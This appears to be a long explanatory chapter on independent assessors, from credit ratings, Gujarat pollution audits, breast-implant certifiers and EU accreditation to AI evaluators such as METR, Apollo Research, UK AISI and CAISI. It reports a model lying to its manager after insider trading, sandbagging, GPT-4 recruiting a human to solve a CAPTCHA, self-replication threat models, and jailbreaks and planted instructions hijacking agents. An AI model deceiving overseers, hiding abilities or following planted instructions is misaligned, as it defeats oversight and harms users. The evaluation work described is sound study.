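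S&P had made an error by combining a saving measured from one forecast with a different forecast. The error mattered more than S&P admitted, because it doubled the projected rise in US debt between 2015 and 2021 from six percentage points of GDP to 12. S&P expected France, which kept its AAA, to owe 83 per cent of GDP in 2015, more than the United States. It justified treating the two countries differently by the direction of their debt after 2015, arguing that France's would by then be starting to fall.

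The corrected debt was still rising, so the argument held, though less strongly. Bellows complained that S&P had lost its economic reason and switched to a political one. But politics is a legitimate reason to doubt a government that borrows in its own currency. Such a government can nearly always find the money to pay, and in 2011 the most likely cause of a missed payment was Congress refusing to allow more borrowing.

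### Whom the market believed

On the following Monday investors rushed to buy the bonds that S&P had just downgraded. This raised the bonds' prices and so lowered their yield, the return a new buyer gets. The yield on ten-year Treasury notes fell from 2.56 to 2.32 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Treasury bond yields plunge as panicked buyers ignore downgrade* (2011). Two days later the government sold $24 billion of new ten-year notes at 2.14 per cent, the lowest yield at any ten-year auction up to then. Share prices fell heavily. Moody's and Fitch had meanwhile reaffirmed their top ratings for the United States (Goodwin, 2011).

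On the day S&P downgraded US government debt, the Federal Reserve (2011) and three other agencies announced that banks could go on treating Treasury securities as before when calculating their capital, which removed one reason to sell them. S&P's opinion therefore had very little legal force over banks in this case, and investors who disagreed with it could ignore it.

Bellows had appealed to the millions of investors who judge America's credit "every minute of every day", but low yields alone do not show that those investors believed the Treasury. The European Central Bank's *What are the consequences of the downgrade* (2011) gives several other reasons why yields stayed low. Investors had few other safe places to put their money, forecasts of economic growth were getting worse, and on 9 August the Federal Reserve promised to keep short-term interest rates low until mid-2013. Someone who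 fully accepted S&P's verdict could still have bought Treasury notes that week, because AA+ is the second-highest of more than twenty grades and shares looked far more dangerous.

Prices in the smaller market for default insurance give a better idea of what investors thought about the risk of default. The cost of insuring US debt for one year surged in July, before Congress reached its deal, but soon fell back. Investors had evidently worried about the brinkmanship that S&P later criticised, and worried less once the immediate danger had passed. They seem to have been watching Congress rather than waiting to hear from S&P or the Treasury, though the market was tiny, so its prices reflect the views of relatively few people.

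Fitch joined S&P in August 2023 by cutting the United States to AA+, citing rising deficits and repeated political gridlock. Fortune (2023) reports that officials in Washington criticised that decision too. The government has kept paying its bondholders, but this is little evidence of who was right, since a borrower rated AA+ is also very likely to pay.

In 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that it had inflated its mortgage ratings while claiming to be independent of the banks that paid for them. S&P alleged that the government was punishing it for the downgrade. It withdrew this claim in 2015, when it settled with the department and a group of states for $1.375 billion. According to Fortune (2015), the settlement contained no finding that S&P had broken the law.

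A retraction made as part of a settlement is weak evidence. Two other facts are stronger. Attorney General Eric Holder said that the investigation began in November 2009, long before the downgrade, and another official, Stuart Delery, said that the department had handed over about 290 million documents that S&P could search for an improper motive. The downgrade might still have made officials more eager to sue. A government that regulates the agency rating it will find that suspicion hard to dispel, even when it has a good case.

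### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The history of credit ratings cannot show what would have happened if somebody else had chosen and paid the raters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested that kind of change with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Factories hired and paid their own auditors. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

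Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. The regulator assumed the reports were unreliable and made little use of them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

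1. The research team assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These "backchecks" resemble Medicare's validation surveys of hospitals.
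4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were close to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also did backchecks at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

At the plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7 per cent of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, as over the legal limit. The backchecks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors put 73 per cent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the backchecks. The auditors were probably inventing numbers that would not attract attention. If plants had been keeping their emissions just under the limit to save money, the backchecks would have clustered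 there too.

Across all pollutants, these auditors reported readings as legal about 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. Under the new system the gap shrank by roughly 80 per cent, to about five points. Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution when the plant was not paying them, so the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

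The plants responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between readings. Most of the drop was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

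The worst polluters had made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that accurate reports gave only these plants a strong reason to cut pollution, because the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than one case in ten when pollution was under one and a half times the limit, but in more than seven in ten when it was over ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also had a large influence on the average, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11.

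The experiment can't show which of the four parts produced the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them together. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Higher pay alone probably would not have helped, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money without reporting more accurately. Random assignment and backchecks probably each depended on the other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient one would go on winning customers despite an occasional bad backcheck. The Gujarat experiment therefore doesn't show that central payment works without the other three parts.

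The trial also lasted only two years, and with more time the auditors might have learned to bribe the people doing the backchecks. Smoke and waste water are also unusually easy to backcheck, because two competent people with the same equipment should get similar readings, but a second opinion on a mortgage security would have depended on another forecast of house prices.

### Breast implants and the certifier's liability

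Another way to discipline an assessor is to let the victims of its mistakes sue it. The scandal over breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) tested this in Europe. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

To sell implants in the European Union, PIP needed a certificate from a "notified body", a private organisation that a member state has approved to check medical devices. Manufacturers chose and paid their own notified body. PIP picked the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which checked PIP's quality system and design documents. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French state inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

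Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that an unannounced visit or a look at PIP's purchase records would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, check purchase records or test the implants, but that a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany. In France, one court held the certifier liable in 2013, another reversed that in 2015, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal again found it negligent.

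A certifier that is liable for harm to patients has more reason to pay for an extra inspection, and the state does not have to repeat anyone's tests. But patients have to discover the harm, trace it to the product and prove that the certifier was careless, and the Paris ruling came 11 years after the implants left the market. A certifier facing ruinous claims might also refuse to certify useful devices, or do only what the rules require.

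The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. That rule directly addresses PIP's trick, but manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

### One accreditor per country

Certifiers might shop for a lenient accreditor if manufacturers can shop for a lenient certifier. The EU tries to prevent this with a 2008 regulation that requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body, which may be legally private but exercises public authority. *Analisi G. Caracciolo srl v Regione Siciliana* (2021), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, quotes the regulation's preamble, according to which competition between these bodies could commercialise them, and this would be incompatible with their role as "the last level of control".

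Analisi G. Caracciolo, a Sicilian food-testing laboratory, challenged the monopoly. It was accredited by Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation, a body in the United States. According to European Accreditation, the Sicilian government left the laboratory off its authorised list in March 2017 because it had no accreditation from Accredia, Italy's national body. The laboratory sued, and a Sicilian court eventually asked the Court of Justice whether a body from outside the EU could accredit such laboratories and whether the monopoly was valid.

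On 6 May 2021 the Court upheld the monopoly. A laboratory must normally use the accreditor of its own member state, and may use another member state's only in a few cases, such as when its own country has none. It can't use an accreditor from outside the EU for its work in the EU. Germany's national accreditor, DAkkS, whose own monopoly the ruling confirmed, welcomed the decision in *ECJ classifies accreditations from third countries as unlawful*.

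The ruling does not imply that Perry Johnson's standards were low, and nobody had to show that the Sicilian laboratory tested food badly. The law firm Noerr points out in *ECJ prohibits “accreditation shopping” in third countries* (2021) that laboratories still depend on a good relationship with their national accreditor. A laboratory that thinks its accreditor is mistaken can appeal, but it can't get a second opinion that counts. National accreditors evaluate one another, which should catch a careless accreditor but is less likely to catch a mistake they all share.

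### The case for competing assessors

White draws nearly the opposite lesson from credit ratings. He blames the regulators who made everyone use the same three firms, and proposes that regulators stop delegating safety judgements to the agencies. A bank would have to persuade its regulator that the bonds it held were safe, but it could use any adviser it liked, and new firms could compete by offering better methods. He adds in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* that stricter rules for raters would make it even harder for new firms to start.

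Some evidence supports him. A few small raters paid by investors, such as Egan-Jones, survived for years without official recognition, so some customers must have found their opinions worth buying. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. And in August 2011, two other large agencies disagreed with S&P. Investors in a country with a single official rater would not have had those other opinions.

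Congress told the SEC in 2006 to stop keeping new raters out, and by early 2010 there were ten recognised firms, but White himself finds that the added competition had little substantial effect. More competition could even do harm where the issuer chooses the rater. Suppose each rater passes a bad bond by honest mistake 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the issuer needs only one pass, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent, with three raters to choose from, and about 89 per cent with ten. If an investor instead asks three raters and buys only when all of them approve, the chance that the bad bond gets through is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent.

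Competition between assessors therefore protects people much better when those who rely on the verdict choose the assessor. White's plan only partly achieves this, because a bank that wants higher returns may look for an adviser who will call risky bonds safe, and the plan relies on the bank's regulator to notice. Investor-paid raters also still have the problem that the photocopier created, since customers can share a rating with people who have not paid for it.

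## The first AI evaluators and safety institutes, 2022 to mid-2025

One of the first outside teams to test a leading AI model for catastrophic risks did not charge the model's developer, but depended on it for access.

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 and began evaluating models at a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Her team there, ARC Evals, later became METR. Barnes said in the podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that OpenAI had invited the team to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. ARC wanted to know whether the model could copy itself onto new computers and gather money and other resources. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC found it "ineffective" at this. But ARC tested only earlier versions of the model and could not fine-tune them (train them further for particular tasks). The released version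 was better in some of the areas that had limited the earlier ones.

Most people heard about only one episode from these tests. GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. Like the Tinker tornado forecast of 1948, the story spread because anyone could understand it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the account and suggested hiring a worker. Barnes told Filan that the team had been "messing around" and had not considered the result significant.

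In 2024 METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal role in release decisions. Barnes also told Filan that she had signed a secret non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, and that she sold the last of her OpenAI shares in 2023, after pledging 80 per cent of them to charity. Those ties are a reason for caution, but METR's confidentiality agreements probably did more to limit what the public could learn.

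METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies. It has taken no money from the companies themselves, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes adds in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with them for staff.

### How an evaluation works

METR's first public report, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, and the UK AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describe much the same procedure:

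1. The evaluators work out how a model could cause serious harm. This is the threat model. METR's was an AI system that earns money, buys computing power, installs itself on new machines and changes its approach when a strategy fails.
2. They choose tasks to stand in for the threat, since they can't let a model commit real crimes. METR chose 12, ranging from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a Harvard student's login details with a fraudulent email. The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.
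3. They get access to the model. Ordinary customers can only send it requests. UK AISI also wants to fine-tune the model, switch off its safeguards, and test a version that its developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.
4. They try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. METR connected GPT-4 and Claude to software that let them run programs, browse the web and delegate work to copies of themselves. During one attempt at the email task the model refused to continue ten times, and each time a researcher replaced the refusal with a more willing sentence and let the model carry on from there.
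5. They score the attempts. METR's researchers marked each one as complete, partly complete or not complete. In its hacking tests, UK AISI often hides a piece of text in a computer system, so that software can check whether the model found it.
6. They decide what the scores imply about the threat.

METR tried four combinations of model and software on each of the 12 tasks, and the combinations completed only the easiest ones. In the email task, one of them researched a different person with the same name as the target and wrote a message tailored to that person's interests. Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks they thought were easier than surviving and spreading without human help, so they concluded that these systems were far from able to do that.

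The tasks are often the weakest part of the procedure. A medical exam is a fair test of a human doctor, but a model may pass it and still be a poor doctor. A task can also be unfair in ways its designers miss. Barnes told Filan that an Anthropic engineer scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending the whole time on an ambitious idea that did not work.

Testers may also choose a scoring method after seeing the results, when they know which method will give the answer they expect. The UK AI Safety Institute tries to prevent this by writing down its methods and the general form of its conclusions before it receives the model. Nobody had done this for FitzRoy's storm warnings, so people could argue for years about their accuracy by counting in different ways.

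### Why finding nothing proves less

Testers know a model can do a dangerous task if it completes the task without help, but if it fails, they know only that they could not get it to succeed with the tools and time they had. After release, someone else may get it to succeed by fine-tuning it or writing better software for it.

Suppose testers detect a dangerous ability in 60 per cent of the models that have it, and wrongly report it in 2 per cent of those that don't. Someone who initially gives a model a 50 per cent chance of having the ability should raise that to 97 per cent after a positive result, but lower it only to 29 per cent after a negative one. If poor access halved the detection rate to 30 per cent, a positive result would still raise the chance to 94 per cent, but a negative one would lower it only to 42 per cent. A developer that restricts access therefore mostly weakens negative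 results, the ones that would reassure people.

Evaluators can make a negative result stronger by helping the model and showing that it still fails. In the GPT-4 tests, a person operated the web browser for the model because METR expected better browsing tools to appear soon. The model still failed at other obstacles. METR had also forecast how far the public would surpass its results once GPT-4 was available. The actual improvement was at the low end of its forecast (Filan), which gives METR a small but useful track record.

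But this record covers only one model. Kinniment and colleagues declined to extend their reassurance to the next generation, which they took to mean models trained with about 100 times as much effective computing power. They were right to be careful. METR once listed finding new cybersecurity flaws among the things AI would probably be able to do one day, but has since removed it because AI can now do it.

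Models might also fail on purpose to hide what they can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Barnes thought this was implausible for the models of the time but increasingly plausible for later ones.

### Apollo Research and the commercial testers

Apollo Research began in 2023 to study whether models deceive the people who use or oversee them. For the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England that November, it asked a language model to manage a fictional company's shares, told it that insider trading was illegal, and then gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70 per cent of the time and often lied to its manager about it. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) warns that this one example does not show how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

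Apollo Research at first worked under the legal umbrella of a charity, Rethink Priorities, and relied on philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records one grant of $2,178,700. In its founding announcement, Apollo said it might sell audits but was wary of the incentives this would create. In January 2026 it became a for-profit public benefit corporation, saying that a non-profit would struggle to meet demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors, set up a team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and reserved one of its three board seats for a director whose duty is to put the mission first. Apollo still evaluates leading companies' models, and such companies are also natural customers for its tools. Medicare's regulators worried about a similar conflict of interest when hospital accreditors sold consulting.

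Other testers were businesses from the start:

- Irregular, founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack, and AI developers are its main customers. It gets access before release and judges how much a model would help an attacker of a given skill. In 2025 it concluded that OpenAI's o3 could give a moderately skilled one some limited help.
- Gray Swan, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded, sells security tools and runs contests with cash prizes for breaking models' safeguards. In a contest in spring 2025, which UK AISI supported, people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Such contests can show that a safeguard fails, but not that it will hold against the next attacker. One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board.
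- Scale AI earned most of its money by preparing training data for AI developers, and added a testing laboratory in 2023. In February 2025 it became the first private company that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to test models on its behalf. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale and hired its chief executive.

A tester's independence can thus change quickly, and a customer who checked Scale's ownership in February would have been out of date by June.

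### Two governments start testing

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the British institute's mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. The paper argued that companies did most of the testing themselves, that outsiders could not verify the results, and that only a government could run tests that depend on national security secrets. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of public money. The American one was part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for its first year.

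Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. According to the UK AI Safety Institute, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed at the summit to collaborate on safety tests. But *Safety first?* (2024), published the following May by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, cited reports that three of the four main developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested. It also warned that a company could let UK AISI test one version of a model and then release another.

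The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) wrote that its tests were "not comprehensive assessments" and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe.'" It described itself as a secondary check on developers, who remained responsible for their own release decisions. It later explained that the science was too young for outside tests to support confident assurances of safety.

The institute also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could rig a model to pass, for example by training it on the test questions. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from following the institute's reasoning.

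### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes soon tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release, looking at hacking, biology and the ability to write software and improve AI systems. The joint reports they published in November and December, after each model was on sale, gave the public a chance to compare the institutes.

The American institute got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of its attempts. No law made Claude's release depend on this result. The institutes' results on o1's hacking ability were inconsistent.

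| Hacking tests of o1 | o1 solved | Best comparison model solved |
|---|---|---|
| US institute, 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 46% |

o1 ranked first in the American institute's tests but not in the British institute's, most likely because the two used different tasks and different software around the models. Its lead in the American tests was also only four tasks. Because the institutes published both results in the same report, readers could avoid wrongly concluding that one institute was incompetent. The US Weather Bureau had treated a second opinion very differently in 1900, when it tried to keep Cuban hurricane forecasts out of the country.

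### New names and missions

On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyber-attacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start.

That was only partly true. The institute's original work included AI's effects on society, and it had already found evidence of bias. In one test, a model advised a teenager who liked French and history to become a diplomat 93 per cent of the time if the parents were affluent, and 13 per cent of the time if they were less affluent (UK AI Safety Institute). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias from the institute's remit. Supporters of the cut could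 reply that a small institute does better work on fewer subjects, and that other researchers can study bias without access to military secrets.

The American institute's change was more openly political. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had told scientists working with the institute to drop references to AI safety and fairness and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would test for "demonstrable" risks such as hacking and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and resist foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

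CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements, and most of the risks on its list were ones its predecessor had already tested for. The changes therefore gave little reason to distrust a hacking score from either body, but more reason to ask which risks each had stopped testing for and whether CAISI would judge American models as strictly as foreign ones.

### When the state should do its own testing

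Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked for guidance in nine other fields, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. In general, public bodies did more of the checking where the dangers were severe or uncertain, safety was expensive to verify, the information was sensitive, and a few large firms dominated the industry. Public bodies collect and judge the evidence on nuclear cybersecurity themselves, while private firms do most of the checking of radio devices, which are numerous and rarely very dangerous.

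From these cases they derived a procedure for deciding who should test:

1. Ask how critical the test is. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. A large number of tests and little secret information favour private auditors.
3. Pick the kind of assessor that fits both answers: a public body, an auditor that a public body appoints, an auditor that the company selects, or the company's own staff.

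Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that concern critical risks and require deep access to a model or sensitive information. Under state oversight, private auditors could review a company's risk management and computer security, and run standard question sets that need only ordinary access to the model. A public body in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff for its role, including up to a dozen people to investigate a single threat. In February 2024, UK AISI had about two dozen researchers.

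The argument for state testing of the most dangerous abilities is convincing for tests that involve weapons secrets, which few private firms could lawfully hold, but weaker for other tests. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well the nine systems work, so their cases show who usually does the checking rather than who does it best. Medicare's state inspectors, for example, were far from consistent. Stein and colleagues also rate public bodies as highly independent, but they published in 2024, before ministers in both countries changed the institutes' missions.

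Its second kind of assessor, an auditor appointed by a public body, deserves more attention than it has received. The economists tried a similar system in Gujarat, where factories could not choose their own auditors. With such auditors, governments could draw on private expertise without letting developers choose their own assessors.

### Do evaluators lend developers credibility?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little unless a regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market. It compared the voluntary system to one in which drug companies set the standards for their own drugs and regulators could not refuse approval.

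Some critics go further and say that evaluators do harm. A developer can announce that respected outsiders tested its model, and the public may take this as approval, whatever the outsiders concluded. The critics also think evaluations put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the developer may go ahead unless somebody else shows that the model is dangerous. An evaluator that depends on developers for access, and hires from the same small circle of people as they do, also has reason to stay on good terms with those developers.

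Barnes largely accepted the point about power, telling Filan that METR had "very little ability" to provide oversight because nothing obliged companies to give it access and it usually needed their permission to publish. She saw METR's main job as working out which tests would show that a model was safe, so that a government, a company or another evaluator could run them. Defenders of this approach add that legislators can't easily require a test before someone has developed it.

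That is a good reason to develop evaluations, but it does not resolve the complaint about credibility. METR and UK AISI both published careful statements of what their work could not show, but people who saw only the evaluators' names in a developer's announcement would not have read those statements. More than a year after GPT-4's release, METR had to correct the belief that it was an auditor. The risk of false reassurance would be smaller if evaluators had guaranteed access and the right to publish what they found. In mid-2025, neither Britain nor the United States had a law giving them either.

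## Government measurements that outsiders disputed, September 2025 to July 2026

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because the Chinese company publishes their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, so critics of the government's results could test the same models themselves. ARC, by contrast, had needed an invitation from OpenAI to test GPT-4 before its release.

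On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agents, models that act for a user, for example by handling email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to read. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

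Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was far more cautious. It wrote that its measurements had known limitations and that it was not asserting any model's superiority "on any specific task or in general", according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The software developer Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's report a "hit piece". Hartford pointed out that CAISI had found no spyware, and that running the weights on a private computer sends nothing to China. CAISI did not claim otherwise in its main findings. But in its simulations, hijacked agents gave away users' login details, which could happen on any computer with an internet connection.

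Hartford also complained, wrongly, that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. CAISI had included OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, but one such model is too few to show whether weak safeguards are particular to DeepSeek or common to open models. Another of Hartford's objections is fair. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did, but its main findings include no matching figure for American government narratives.

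Neither side was neutral, since Hartford makes "uncensored" models and CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry. A third party could rerun the public benchmarks, but not the private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released a much stronger model, V4 Pro, in late April 2026. A week later, CAISI (2026) reported that the model trailed the best American models by about eight months. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five subject areas. Two were not public: PortBench, which CAISI built, and a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that only a few outsiders may have seen.

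| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
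| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, released the previous August. Both were judging the model's overall ability, so the findings conflict, and the choice of tests explains most of the difference. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes it unlikely that CAISI had set the model up badly.

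V4 Pro nearly kept up with GPT-5.5 on most of the public tests but fell far behind on both private ones, possibly because its training data included the public questions or close copies of them. However, V4 Pro did worst on the hacking benchmark, which is also public (CAISI estimated this score from a sample of the tasks). A simpler explanation is that the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the models, since all three score above 90 per cent. Either way, a developer that reports mainly public tests will tend to make its model look closer to the leaders than it is.

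The cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. In 2025 CAISI had found that an American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. This time it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token (the short piece of text by which developers charge). V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. CAISI published this after its minister had boasted about the earlier report, which is some evidence that politics did not determine its numbers.

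CAISI would have found a very different saving with a different comparison model. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was about as good at short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models reliably solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's figure is more useful to a business looking for the cheapest adequate model, while UK AISI's is more relevant to how cheap hacking might become.

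Congress was among CAISI's readers. In June, a letter about the centre from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited the V4 Pro evaluation.

### How a test score becomes a lag in months

To combine scores from different tests, CAISI uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student who gets eight hard questions right may be better than one who gets nine easy ones right, so the method estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. CAISI treats AI models as the students. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, the model's chance of completing the task is

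*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

The chance of success is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, about 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher, and about 27 per cent when ability is one unit lower. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

CAISI then converts ability into a score on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 14 times in 15.

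Converting a gap in points into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the leading models improve. If they gain 50 points a month, a model 400 points behind them is eight months behind. But the gap and the rate of improvement both depend on the tasks. In the invented example below, the same model takes two sets of tests, and the combined figures are simple averages.

| Tests | Gap to the leader | Leader's gain per month | Lag |
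|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 100 points | 25 points | 4 months |
| Long programming and hacking tasks | 700 points | 75 points | 9.3 months |
| Both, with equal weight | 400 points | 50 points | 8 months |

An assessor could cut this model's measured lag from eight months to four by dropping the programming and hacking tasks, without falsifying any scores.

CAISI's results also depend on how it weighted the benchmarks. It gave its five subjects equal weight and divided each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine in the table, so it counts three times as much as each mathematics test. CAISI also used older benchmarks to fit its trend, and these may change that ratio. Equal weights are reasonable, but a company that wanted a model only for programming would choose different ones.

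The formula also gives each model a single ability score, which implies that the more capable model should do better on every kind of task. V4 Pro's results do not quite fit. It scored far lower than Opus 4.6 on hacking and PortBench, but slightly higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. Those small leads may be chance. The "eight months behind" figure averages subjects in which V4 Pro was almost level with others in which it was far behind.

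### Four other measures of the gap

Other assessors measured the gap between American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) is an annual university survey of the field. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, combines many benchmarks into its own index. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, does the same in *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

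| Assessor | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier, April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford HAI | Top US and Chinese models on Arena, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 60 and 52 on its index |

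Stanford's 2.7 per cent, which looks like the sharpest contradiction of CAISI, measures something different from what CAISI measured. It comes from Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying scores as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a ByteDance model. That 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage gap itself means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any of the predictions. Voters with everyday questions also may not notice that one model is much better at long programming tasks.

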